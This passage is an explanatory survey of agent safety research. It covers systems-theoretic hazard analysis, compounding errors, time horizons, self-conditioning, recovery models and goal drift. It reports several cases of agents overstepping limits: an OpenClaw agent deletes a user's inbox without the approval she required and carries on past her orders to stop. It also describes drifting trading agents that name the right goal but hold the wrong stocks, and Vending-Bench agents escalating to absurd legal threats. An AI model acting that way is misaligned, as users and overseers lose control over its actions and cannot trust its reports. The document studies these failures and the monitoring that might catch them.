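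Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the two methods on the same agent. Leveson and Thomas report that in many comparisons on other systems, STPA found every scenario that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. But they are the method's main advocates, and none of those comparisons involved language-model agents.

### STPA on a company's coding agent

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, come closest to a comparison. They applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent inside a generic AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. They decided against FMEA because it catalogues the failures of individual components, so their study can't show what FMEA would have missed. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* suggests FMEA might have found more than they assumed. The version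 it proposes covers unclear escalation paths, people's excessive trust in automation, and communication failures between agents.

Their STPA has three controllers: a safety oversight team, the company's software engineers and the agent. The process they control is the company's code. In one unsafe action, the oversight team orders the agent to stop only after it has produced something harmful. In one scenario, the team recognises the danger, but the company's procedure for approving a shutdown takes too long. In another, the warning gets stuck in a queue before it reaches the team.

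Monitoring delays are good evidence for looking beyond the agent's own steps. Carlucci and colleagues question, among other details, a monitoring delay of 30 minutes. An agent that takes a step every ten seconds would complete 180 steps in that time. They also note that Anthropic and OpenAI had described monitoring sessions only after they ended, so a risk score might arrive after a reviewer had accepted the code. OpenAI's newer monitor, which can pause a session, shortens this delay.

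The other two methods found different things. STECA, which looks for gaps in the description of how a system should work, produced about 50 items from AI companies' published safety frameworks and from regulations. One is that the public record identifies who may expand an agent's deployment but not who may reduce it. FRAM, which studies how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to an accident, drew attention to code review. Because the agent's explanation arrives with its code, even a careful reviewer tends to confirm what the agent says it did. Carlucci and colleagues discarded two early FRAM findings, one because it was unrealistic under the safeguards they had assumed and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management.

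These findings don't show that any particular company has these problems. The study was based on public descriptions, and a gap in those may only mean that the company hasn't published the answer.

### Objections

Two analysts can study the same system, draw different diagrams and identify different hazards. Carlucci and colleagues accept this but reply that STPA makes each judgement visible, so others can challenge it. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the variation by having language models carry out STPA inside a fixed structure. Their software creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action. The model must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply, so no combination is overlooked.

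The output still depended on the model. Across models from five vendors, the software listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system, although some of that range presumably reflects differences between the systems. When Tetteh and colleagues applied the software to its own design, a strong pair of models recovered 18 of its 21 principles for writing an analysis and all 8 for governing the tool. A weaker pair recovered 12 of the 21 and 3 of the 8. Some disagreement between analyses is only in wording, however. The first comparison found total disagreement because the models had given the same controllers different names. For most kinds of entry, a later method that matched shared words still found 43 to 61 percentage points less agreement than one that compared meanings.

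STPA also produces no probabilities. It assumes a worst-case environment and includes an unsafe action even when a safeguard exists, because the safeguard might fail. The resulting list can be long, with little indication of which entries are likely. Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank their findings because the public record contains no data on how often such events occur. An analyst can still rank entries by the severity of the loss they lead to.

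Applying FMEA to an agent doesn't necessarily make its scores better founded. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates the severity of agent failures but states that the ratings are author-assigned, illustrative and unvalidated. The occurrence score of 3 in the calendar agent's row is also invented. A developer who has measured how often the email tool leaks can use that figure in FMEA but has no place for it in STPA. Without such measurements, multiplying the three scores mainly makes guesses look precise.

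The process model is harder to inspect in a language model than in a brake controller, where an engineer can look up the variable that records whether the aircraft has landed. A language model has no such variable for "the meeting has moved", and what it writes about its beliefs may not match what drives its next action. This affects only the scenarios, because hazards, constraints and unsafe actions all refer to true states of the system, and the analyst can write them without knowing what the model believes. For the scenarios, the analyst can at least check what feedback reached the agent and when. Leveson and Thomas also apply STPA to pilots, whose beliefs can't be inspected directly either. It remains hard to distinguish an agent that misread an error message from one that ignored it, and the two may need different remedies.

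The last objection concerns general-purpose agents. Doshi and colleagues restrict their method to agents with a narrow task because nobody can state precise safety requirements for an agent that might do anything. Carlucci and colleagues partly avoid this problem by fixing the setting instead of the task. Their coding agent can do many things, but the company it works in has a definite list of six losses and eight hazards.

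One drawback of analysing the control loop is that the results are more general. Barrett and colleagues, for example, require safeguards to match the capabilities of the deployed model, and a developer can't turn that into a check on a tool call as directly as "email every attendee after an update". The diagram of the loop may also go out of date, since an agent that starts other agents partway through a run adds controllers the analyst didn't include. Barrett and colleagues limited their framework to a simple arrangement in normal operation, and say that it doesn't yet fully address systems with several agents or systems that modify themselves.

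## Do errors compound over a run?

A developer can measure an agent's step accuracy, or how often it gets a single step right, much more easily than she can measure how its runs end. To infer run outcomes from step accuracy, she must assume that errors are *independent*, so that one error makes the next neither more nor less likely, and *permanent*, so that the agent never recovers from one. If both assumptions hold, step accuracy determines how often runs fail, and reading trajectories adds nothing to the estimate.

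### Success as a power of step accuracy

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p. It gets two steps right with probability p × p, and all n steps of a run right with probability

P(success) = pⁿ

At 99% per step, a run of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time. Solving for n gives the length at which success falls to a chosen level s:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

If errors are independent and any error fails the run, an agent with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step run. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps, so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the feasible run about ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) concludes that gains that look negligible on a test of single steps can greatly extend the length of the tasks a model can finish.

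Pessimists use the same formula to argue that language models must fail at long tasks, usually by applying it to each token. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, while the rest become more predictable as text accumulates. A similar objection applies to agents. If the calendar agent needlessly lists its events a second time, the extra step doesn't ruin the run. If only 10 steps in a run of 100 can ruin it, 99% accuracy on those steps gives a 90% chance of success, instead of the 37% obtained by counting all 100. Using the formula therefore requires knowing how many steps can ruin the run, which can't be determined by counting the entries in its record.

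A *compounding error* makes later errors more likely or more harmful. The formula pⁿ models neither effect, so under it errors accumulate but do not compound.

### Ord's half-life

The research organisation METR publishes the best-known data on how agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer. It measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it. An agent's 50% *time horizon* is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time.

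Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, observed that a very simple rule fits METR's early data about as well as the curve METR had used. The rule is that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human time, known in statistics as a constant *hazard*. Success then declines like the radioactivity of a sample, with the 50% horizon T₅₀ as the half-life:

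P(success on a task of length t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The rule also predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon a seventh and the 99% horizon a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord considered this close enough to the predicted third, given the noise.

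He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, any of which can make the whole task fail, and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes. People did better on long tasks than the rule predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks that took an hour and a half, which implies a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%.

Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, k, that determines how the hazard changes during a task. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls if k is lower and rises if k is higher. The estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans.

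The choice of curve greatly changes the estimated horizon at high reliability. The last model that METR added to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, in May 2026, was an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If the 50% horizon is 16 hours, a constant hazard gives a 99% horizon of 14 minutes, while a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 gives less than one minute. METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord reports that its 99% horizon is about twenty times as long. He concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. Horizons also measure success rather than harm, since an agent can fail a task harmlessly or leak a medical appointment and still complete the task.

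Human time is an imperfect measure of how much an agent has to get right. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely increases between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then climbs steadily. A constant risk of failure per minute can't produce such a flat stretch. The human times for 29% of the tasks are also expert estimates, because METR had no valid timings of people doing them.

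### Why the curve cannot settle it

A mixture of easy and hard tasks produces a falling hazard, as Ord noted in his first paper, so a falling hazard does not by itself show that agents make their fatal mistakes early and become safer as they go.

Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on every task, with a half-life of 30 minutes on hard tasks and 8 hours on easy ones, and that half the tasks are hard. On one-hour tasks, it succeeds on 25% of the hard ones and 92% of the easy ones, or 58% overall. On two-hour tasks, it succeeds on 6% and 84%, or 45% overall. Someone who sees only the overall figures would infer that 42% of runs fail in the first hour and only 23% of the remaining runs fail in the second. The failure rate falls because the surviving runs are mostly on easy tasks, not because the agent has become more reliable.

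Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves a general version of this. Even an accurate success curve of the kind METR fits can never rule out a hazard that rises within each task. Zhao then shows that running each task twice can help. In the example, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed is the average of 0.25² and 0.92², or 45%, which equals the success rate on two-hour tasks. These two rates always match when the hazard is constant within each task, because two separate hours are as risky as two consecutive ones. If the hazard rises within a task, the second consecutive hour is riskier than the first, so the agent completes a two-hour task less often than it succeeds on both one-hour runs. If the hazard falls, it completes the two-hour task more often.

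Zhao's main analyses of METR's data, which include repeated runs, found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For the five strongest models in METR's first release, including o3 and GPT-5, comparisons between runs started at different times pointed to a rising hazard. In the second release, the results for nine of ten strong models also pointed to a rising hazard across all tasks, but none clearly did on the tasks whose lengths came from timing people.

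Compounding errors would produce a rising hazard. However, the test assumes that a long task is like a short one continued, and METR never observed the same task at two lengths. The same pattern would appear if difficulty for an agent grew faster than the time a human needs. Zhao also assumes that repeated runs are independent once the task is fixed. So Ord's revised claim has lost much of its support, but the support for the opposite claim depends on these assumptions. Researchers have to look at individual steps to find out whether one error leads to another.

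### Does one error make the next more likely?

Sinha and colleagues designed a simple task that requires no planning or outside knowledge, so almost any failure is a mistake in execution. The model receives a dictionary that assigns numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At each turn, it gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

The researchers tested four sizes of Qwen3, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, and three of Gemma3, from 4 to 27 billion, without letting them reason in writing before answering. All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would take 69 turns to reach that failure rate.

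Accuracy on single turns also fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so an inherited error did not count as a new one. The growing length of the context and the buildup of the model's own mistakes in it could both have contributed to the decline.

Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of run length from the effect of earlier errors by replacing the record of earlier turns with an artificial one and varying the share of wrong answers in it. With a fully correct record, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, so length alone reduced accuracy. Accuracy at that turn fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. They call this second effect *self-conditioning*, meaning that a model becomes more likely to err after reading its own errors.

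Larger models stayed more accurate as runs got longer. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3, each with over 200 billion parameters, had nearly perfect accuracy at turn 100 when the record of earlier turns was correct, but their accuracy also fell as the share of errors in that record rose. This may be because models learn in training to continue a text in the style in which it began, so the most plausible continuation of a text full of mistakes is another mistake.

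Thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, behaved differently. Qwen3 with thinking enabled was as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to solve the task instead of continuing the text, or that deleting the reasoning from earlier turns lets the model start fresh each turn. Showing ordinary models only the last few turns also helped, but this works only when the task doesn't depend on older turns. Asking models to check their earlier totals gave mixed results, partly because they made new mistakes while checking.

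A separate test measured how many additions a thinking model could do within one answer while staying at least 80% accurate. GPT-5 did 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet did 432. If errors were independent and permanent, GPT-5's figure would mean about one error in 10,000 additions. Since this test uses a single turn, it can't show whether a model's earlier answers affect its later ones.

Many agents in 2026 think before acting, so the important question is whether the result for thinking models carries over to real tasks. Sinha and colleagues also read the annotations of failed runs on three agent benchmarks, looking for agents that repeated earlier mistakes until they failed. They judged that roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, 48% on ALFWorld and 33% on WebShop resembled self-conditioning. But an agent may repeat a bad search because the shop's website keeps returning the same useless page, and the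 annotations aren't enough to rule that out.

Later work has mostly refined this finding rather than repeated it. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested the same range of Qwen3 models on a simpler task, in which the model wrote down a counter and raised it by one at each step. The counter stayed accurate where the running total had failed, which the paper attributes to the harder arithmetic in the earlier task. The rate of decline therefore depends on what the model has to carry forward, even among very simple tasks. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) tested another kind of repetitive output and found that errors accumulate faster than they would if they were independent. Accuracy collapsed after roughly 10 to 300 items, long before the context was full.

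The running-total experiment also had no environment. When the calendar agent moves the wrong meeting, the error is in both the context and the calendar. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that tests with invented histories can't separate the two, and compares the record of an error with a consequence that persists without it. Removing the error from the history made the agent do worse when the error remained in the environment. Deleting the mistaken move from the context might stop the agent from imitating its own error, but it would also hide why Bob's meeting is at the wrong time.

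### The cost of an error without recovery

Long before language-model agents existed, researchers studied compounding errors in imitation learning, which trains systems to copy an expert. According to *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), a learner's first mistake can take it to situations the expert never encountered, where it has no examples to copy and is likely to err again. Recordings of expert drivers, for example, had this gap because the drivers seldom veered off course.

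Suppose the learner errs with probability ε at each of T steps while it is in situations like those in its training data, and that every step from its first error onward adds one unit of loss. An error at the first step can then add T units, an error at the second T − 1, and so on. Multiplying each of these by ε and adding them gives about εT²/2, so the expected loss grows with the square of the run's length. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that the loss is at most on the order of εT², and it can never exceed T.

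If the learner can get back on course, the cost grows much more slowly. Let u be the most that one mistake can add to the total cost when the expert takes over right after it. The bound is then roughly uεT, provided that ε is the error rate in situations the learner itself reaches. The 2010 paper's training method, DAgger, aims for this by letting the learner act, asking the expert what the learner should have done in the situations it reached, and training on the answers.

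The table uses an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and assumes that a recoverable mistake costs five units.

| Steps (T) | Each error costs one unit (εT) | Recovery possible (uεT) | No recovery (εT²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 1 | 40 |

Doubling the length of a run doubles the bound in the middle columns and quadruples it in the last. The bounds for two agents with the same ε can therefore differ by a factor of twenty or more, and a step score alone isn't enough to determine which column applies.

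*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) later proved that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth in the worst case, even if it can query the expert as it goes. The proof uses a problem in which an agent that enters an unfamiliar situation cannot recover. However, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) showed that plain copying, with a suitable measure of error, can achieve linear growth when a single deterministic rule governs every step. It can avoid any dependence on length when the total reward for a run is bounded and the class of rules is simple enough to learn.

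None of these results gives a value of u for a language-model agent. Many such agents are also trained with reinforcement learning on their own runs, which exposes them to the consequences of their mistakes and may teach them to recover.

### Do longer runs fail more often?

If every step carried a separate risk of permanent failure, longer runs of the same task should fail more often. This seemed to hold for coding agents in *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025), where failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones, depending on the agent and benchmark.

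*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) tested the link on 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents, built from 14 language models and 8 software frameworks. Each agent had attempted nearly all of the same 500 programming tasks. Each agent's failed runs were again longer than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But every agent also took more steps on harder tasks, so the extra length might only reflect difficulty.

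The researchers therefore compared different agents on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not. Here the link between run length and failure reversed, with successful runs averaging 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6. Successful runs were longer on 63% of the tasks.

These comparisons don't show that extra steps make an agent succeed. The first confounds length with difficulty, and the second confounds it with the quality of the agent, since better agents may be more thorough. Each agent attempted each task only once, so there are no long and short runs by the same agent on the same task to compare. The study does show that a monitor shouldn't treat length alone as a sign of failure.

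How agents used their steps was more informative. Agents that read more code before their first edit solved more tasks, as did those that spent more of the run testing. On one task, two agents each took 32 steps. The first explored the code and made several failed edits before reaching one that passed its test. The second edited at once, got an error, edited again and repeated this cycle for the rest of the run. Under the pⁿ formula, the first agent's run would count as failed from its first failed edit, even though a later edit passed.

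Direct measurements of recovery are less encouraging. *ReflectPO* (2026) ran Qwen3-8B, a small model, on two tool-use benchmarks and had a stronger model mark the errors. Errors appeared in 79% of runs on one benchmark and 96% on the other. The agent recovered from 19% of its erroneous steps and corrected every error in only 14% of the runs with errors.

Some errors also decide the outcome long before the run ends. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) studied 47 failed coding runs by repeatedly restarting the agent from points along each one and measuring how often it still succeeded. The median deciding step came 28% of the way through the run, so the agent typically spent most of the run working after success had become unlikely. Because the study includes only failed runs, it can't show how often agents recover from similar errors.

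Developers can try to add recovery from outside the model. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's context and environment together so that the agent can return to an earlier point in both, and reports more completed tasks. This requires an environment that the developer controls, so it would not work on Bob's inbox. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the same recovery operation can rescue a failing run or disrupt one that would have succeeded. Choosing when to use it raised success on a set of household tasks from 70.3% to 73.3%.

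### A model with recovery

A small extension of pⁿ can include recovery. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) models an agent's run as a chain of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them. The simplest useful version has two states, on course and off course. Suppose an agent that is on course has a 1% chance of going off course at each step, and an agent that is off course has a 20% chance of returning. If aₜ is the probability of being on course after t steps, then

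aₜ₊₁ = 0.99aₜ + 0.2(1 − aₜ)

The first term covers runs that stay on course and the second covers those that return. Starting from a₀ = 1, the probability settles where departures and returns balance:

a = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.01) ≈ 95%

After 100 steps, then, about 95% of runs are on course, compared with 37% without recovery. But the chance that a run has left its course at least once is still

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

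The table repeats the calculation for other rates of recovery.

| Chance of recovery per step | On course after 100 steps | Off course at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37% | 63% |
| 2% | 68% | 63% |
| 20% | 95% | 63% |
| 50% | 98% | 63% |

A correction rate of 20% per step is high for a small model. At that rate, a model would correct 89% of its errors within ten steps, but Qwen3-8B recovered from only 19% of its errors in the rest of the run. If it typically had ten steps left, its rate was about 2% per step.

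Recovery greatly changes the middle column, which is the relevant one for finishing a task. It does not change the last column, which matters when entering a bad state even once causes harm, as with the email about the medical appointment. A benchmark that scores only the final state of the calendar would count such a run as a success.

Most errors don't leak any information, so 63% is not an estimate of how often runs cause harm. If 1 error in 100 were a leak, about 1% of runs would contain one. A version of the simple formula still applies to such harms, with p as the chance that a step causes no leak. Clustering matters less here than it did for the missed frames, because one leak is enough to make a run harmful.

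Other harms, such as a wrong meeting time, depend on how long the bad state lasts. If an agent has a 20% chance of recovering at each step, about 9% of the 100-step runs stay off course for more than ten steps in a row, so fast recovery prevents most of this kind of harm. Whether recovery makes an agent safer therefore depends on the kind of harm involved.

Recovery can also reduce leaks if ordinary errors make them more likely. Suppose the chance of a leak is 1 in 10,000 at each step while the agent is on course and 1 in 1,000 while it is off course, perhaps because it then writes longer explanations in its emails. Over 100 steps, about 4% of runs would contain a leak if the agent never recovered, and about 1.4% if it had a 20% chance of recovering at each step. A developer would have to measure both leak rates in live runs to find out whether a real agent behaves like this.

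## Are drift and loops visible in any single step?

An agent can go off course without taking any step that looks wrong. Suppose the user asks the calendar agent to keep Fridays light. In the first week, the agent reasonably accepts one Friday meeting. Each week after that, it accepts one more than the week before, treating the previous Friday as normal, and within two months the day is full. *Drift* is this kind of gradual departure from an assigned goal or constraint. In a *tool-call loop*, an agent repeats a tool call, or alternates between several, without making progress.

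Drift and loops resemble the changing labels in the Tempe crash, because the problem is in how one step connects to the next. A check with memory may still detect them, because a step that looks fine by itself may look wrong when compared with the original instruction or with the same step an hour earlier.

### A fund manager under pressure

In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had models manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, which holds an agent's standing instructions, set a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Each time step was one quarter, in which the agent received new prices and could buy and sell stocks. One group of stocks served the assigned goal and another served a competing goal, such as profit, so the agent's purchases indicated which goal it was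 following.

In one setting, the agent spent 30 quarters reading about competitors' success and receiving emails from dissatisfied stakeholders and employees. None of these messages contained an instruction to change its goal. In the goal-switching setting, the system prompt set profit as a temporary goal, a means to the agent's real goal of cutting emissions. The agent had to notice for itself when the fund had grown large enough and then switch back. A further setting added the competitor news and emails after the switch.

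Arike and colleagues measured *drift through actions* against a baseline run without any pressure:

drift = (aligned share in the baseline run) − (aligned share in the tested run)

The aligned share is the fraction of the available budget that the agent invested in stocks serving its assigned goal. The score is the aligned share in the baseline run minus the aligned share under pressure, with negative scores counted as zero. An agent that invested 80% in the baseline run and 60% under pressure scores 0.2. A quarter with 60% in low-emission stocks could look like ordinary caution, but the baseline shows that the agent normally invests more.

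The four 2024 models in the study all drifted under pressure when the prompt simply stated the goal. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was cutting emissions. A more emphatic prompt, which told the agent that this was its only goal and to ignore the other, nearly eliminated the drift.

Goal switching was harder, even with the emphatic prompt. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best. It showed no drift through actions in 240 runs, some of which included a profit phase of 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens.

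The researchers also measured *drift through inaction*, meaning how much of the portfolio the agent left in stocks that it should have sold after the switch. This was consistently larger than drift through action. Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost entirely the right stocks but kept more of the wrong ones after longer profit phases. Checking individual tool calls can't catch this, because every call is correct and the fault is a sale that never happens. "The agent eventually sells the old stocks" is a liveness property, so a monitor that can only halt the agent can't enforce it either.

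The experiment is somewhat artificial, because real agents seldom have two goals that are so clearly incompatible or face such persistent pressure. Arike and colleagues advise against using it to compare future models, since it was already too easy for the best model they tested.

### Drift that passes from one model to another

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the trading simulation with newer models and a simpler measure:

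driftₜ = 0.5 − 0.5 × (aligned holdings − misaligned holdings) / total budget

If the agent has invested all its money, the drift measure equals the share held in the wrong stocks. The measure depends only on the agent's holdings at step t, so it returns to zero if the agent corrects them. In this environment, a check could therefore detect drift from a single snapshot, including a failure to sell stocks, if it were given the goal and the stocks that serve it.

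Only GPT-4o mini drifted under pressure for 30 quarters. GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at zero apart from minor fluctuations.

The researchers then gave each model the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had it continue that run for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly drifted further. The thinking versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but had trouble pursuing it. Only the two GPT-5 models reliably returned to the assigned goal. After a 32-quarter goal-switching phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within ten quarters. The other models typically put new money into the right stocks but did not sell the old ones.

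Results varied considerably between runs of the same model, and each model had only ten runs. Some apparent drift may also be misunderstanding. GPT-5 mini struggled when it wasn't told that the budget included stocks it already held, and followed the goal consistently when it was. Still, developers deliberately create situations like the takeover test when they have a cheap model start a task and a stronger one finish it. A strong model's good performance on its own runs is weak evidence of how it will behave after such a handover.

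One way to check for drift is to ask the agent what its goal is. Arike and colleagues did this at the end of their runs, and the models that drifted most were also the most likely to name the wrong goal. This check looks less useful for the newer models, because an agent that names the right goal but holds the wrong stocks would pass it. A monitor should therefore compare the agent's actions, not its reports, with the goal.

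Short tests of obedience don't predict drift well either. Menon and colleagues gave each model one goal in the system prompt and the opposite goal in the next user message. The GPT-5 models followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B came next, although it drifted in several other settings. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 did very badly on this test, even though they resisted drift better in other settings.

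A drift score measures obedience to the assigned goal, not harm. In a second environment, a hospital emergency room, Menon and colleagues told agents to put insured patients first and then pressed them to treat the most severely ill first. An agent that yields to this pressure is scored as drifting, though many people would prefer what it does. The researchers report that the effect of an inherited record depends heavily on the environment, and they ran the emergency room environment only five times per experiment.

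### Why agents drift

Agents may drift because the goal ends up too far back in the context. Arike and colleagues tested this by replacing the profit phase with one long message that repeated a single token. With one exception, drift scores were much lower than in the original experiment, so distance alone explains little of the drift.

The contents of the context seem to matter more. In the original experiment, the context contained dozens of examples of the agent pursuing profit, and a model may simply continue that pattern. Arike and colleagues tested this by replacing the agent's messages and tool calls in the profit phase with random strings. Drift scores rose with the number of random strings in the context. But an agent that copies random strings can't call a trading tool, and failing to trade counts as drift, so the test is better evidence of imitation than of a change of goal. Most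 of the correlations with the models' original drift scores weren't statistically significant, and the researchers call this evidence only suggestive.

Two models also continued each other's records. GPT-4o mini drifted less after a record by Claude 3.5 Sonnet than after its own. Sonnet had never drifted through its actions after its own record, but showed some of this drift after one by GPT-4o mini. Most of the individual differences were again not significant, but the takeover results with newer models are in the same direction. Imitation would also fit the running-total experiment, in which ordinary models made more mistakes after reading their own mistakes.

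In a cleaner test, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt from profit to cutting emissions after 15 quarters and let the same model continue. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The thinking version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched, as did the GPT and Gemini models. The new goal stayed in the context after the change, so a missing goal doesn't explain why some models failed to switch. Those models followed their earlier decisions instead, perhaps without detecting the change.

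Length may matter more in very long runs, where OpenAI's models were worse at remembering instructions. OpenAI adds that a model trained to remember them stayed aligned for longer, but LessWrong user generichousewife b points out that the company doesn't explain what this training involved. OpenAI's findings need not conflict with the repeated-token test, because one repeated token is much easier to ignore than hours of real work.

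### An instruction lost in a summary

An instruction can also disappear from the context. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so many agents replace the older part of the record with a summary when a run approaches the limit. Developers call this *compaction*. If the summary omits a constraint, the agent continues without it.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, described a likely case on X. She was running an agent on OpenClaw, software for AI agents that work on a user's own computer. Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the agent deleted her entire inbox, although she had told it to ask for confirmation first.

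Yue had asked the agent to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. The same workflow had run safely on a test inbox for weeks. In a post that Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, she explained that the size of her real inbox triggered compaction, during which the agent lost her instruction.

This is Yue's own diagnosis, and no one has independently confirmed it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* mentions another user's theory that the agent had separate instructions to be proactive. Yue replied that she had already deleted every such instruction she could find, but might have missed something.

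Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, Yue sent four messages, beginning with a question about what the agent was doing and ending with an order, in capital letters, to stop. The agent carried on, and one of its commands included a comment about looping until it had cleared everything old. Yue ended up running to the computer. Compaction doesn't easily explain this either, because her orders were too recent for a summary to be the obvious cause. They may have waited in a queue until the agent finished what it was doing, which would be a fault in the control loop.

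Each deletion was presumably a valid call, and some of the messages may have been right to delete. A check without memory would have allowed each deletion unless it banned deletion entirely. But a check that stored the rule "no deletions before approval" outside the agent's context would have blocked the first one. It would need to store only whether Yue had approved, so it would not have to read the whole run.

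It is hard to know which sentences to store, because users state constraints throughout a run, often in passing. A program that copies only the system prompt into each new summary would miss an instruction like Yue's.

Developers regularly report lost context. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that memory and state problems made up 14.7% of all reported issues. Only problems with coordinating and executing the agents' work were more common, at 22.0%. Among the memory and state problems, lost context and inconsistent state were the most common types. These percentages are shares of reported issues, so they don't measure how often a run loses an instruction, and users may never notice that a constraint was lost.

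### How often agents repeat themselves

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and Pan, 2025) presents MAST, a taxonomy of failures, with frequencies from 1,642 records of multi-agent systems. Step repetition made up 15.7% of the failures, and not recognising when to stop made up 12.4%. Derailment from the task, the category closest to drift, accounted for 7.4%, and lost conversation history for 2.8%. The newest model in the data was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the shares may be different today. Multi-agent systems can also loop in ways that a single agent can't, for instance by passing a task back and forth.

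Agents can repeat steps and still succeed. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) labelled its own agents' runs with the MAST categories and found step repetition in 71% of Gemini 3 Flash's successful runs and 59% of its failed ones. An alarm for every repetition would have flagged a larger share of successful runs than failed ones. The paper suggests that some repetition is a natural part of exploring a problem.

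### Breakdowns at the vending machine

Much longer runs produce stranger failures. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine. The agent started with $500, paid a fee of $2 a day, ordered products by email, set prices and instructed a second agent to stock the machine. Each model did five runs of up to 2,000 messages, and most runs used about 25 million tokens. At each step, the model read only the most recent 30,000 tokens of its record, but it could take notes.

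Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But in its worst run, it sold nothing and ended with $476.

That run failed in a way several models shared. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and the agent assumed on the morning of that date that the goods had arrived. When the second agent reported that they weren't in stock, the first looked for a deeper problem instead of waiting a few hours. In this run, Sonnet declared the business closed, saw that the daily fee continued, and tried to report the fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote to a supplier every day demanding a refund for goods that had arrived, and shortened its deadline for legal action from 30 days to one second.

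A judge that saw only the one-second ultimatum would recognise it as absurd, but by then Haiku had been complaining about 77 days of fees. The early mistake is much harder to see in one step, because restocking on the delivery date looks sensible to a judge that has no information about whether the goods have arrived. The simulation emails the agent when products reach its inventory, so a check with memory could have caught the mistake simply by refusing any instruction to stock a product before that email arrived.

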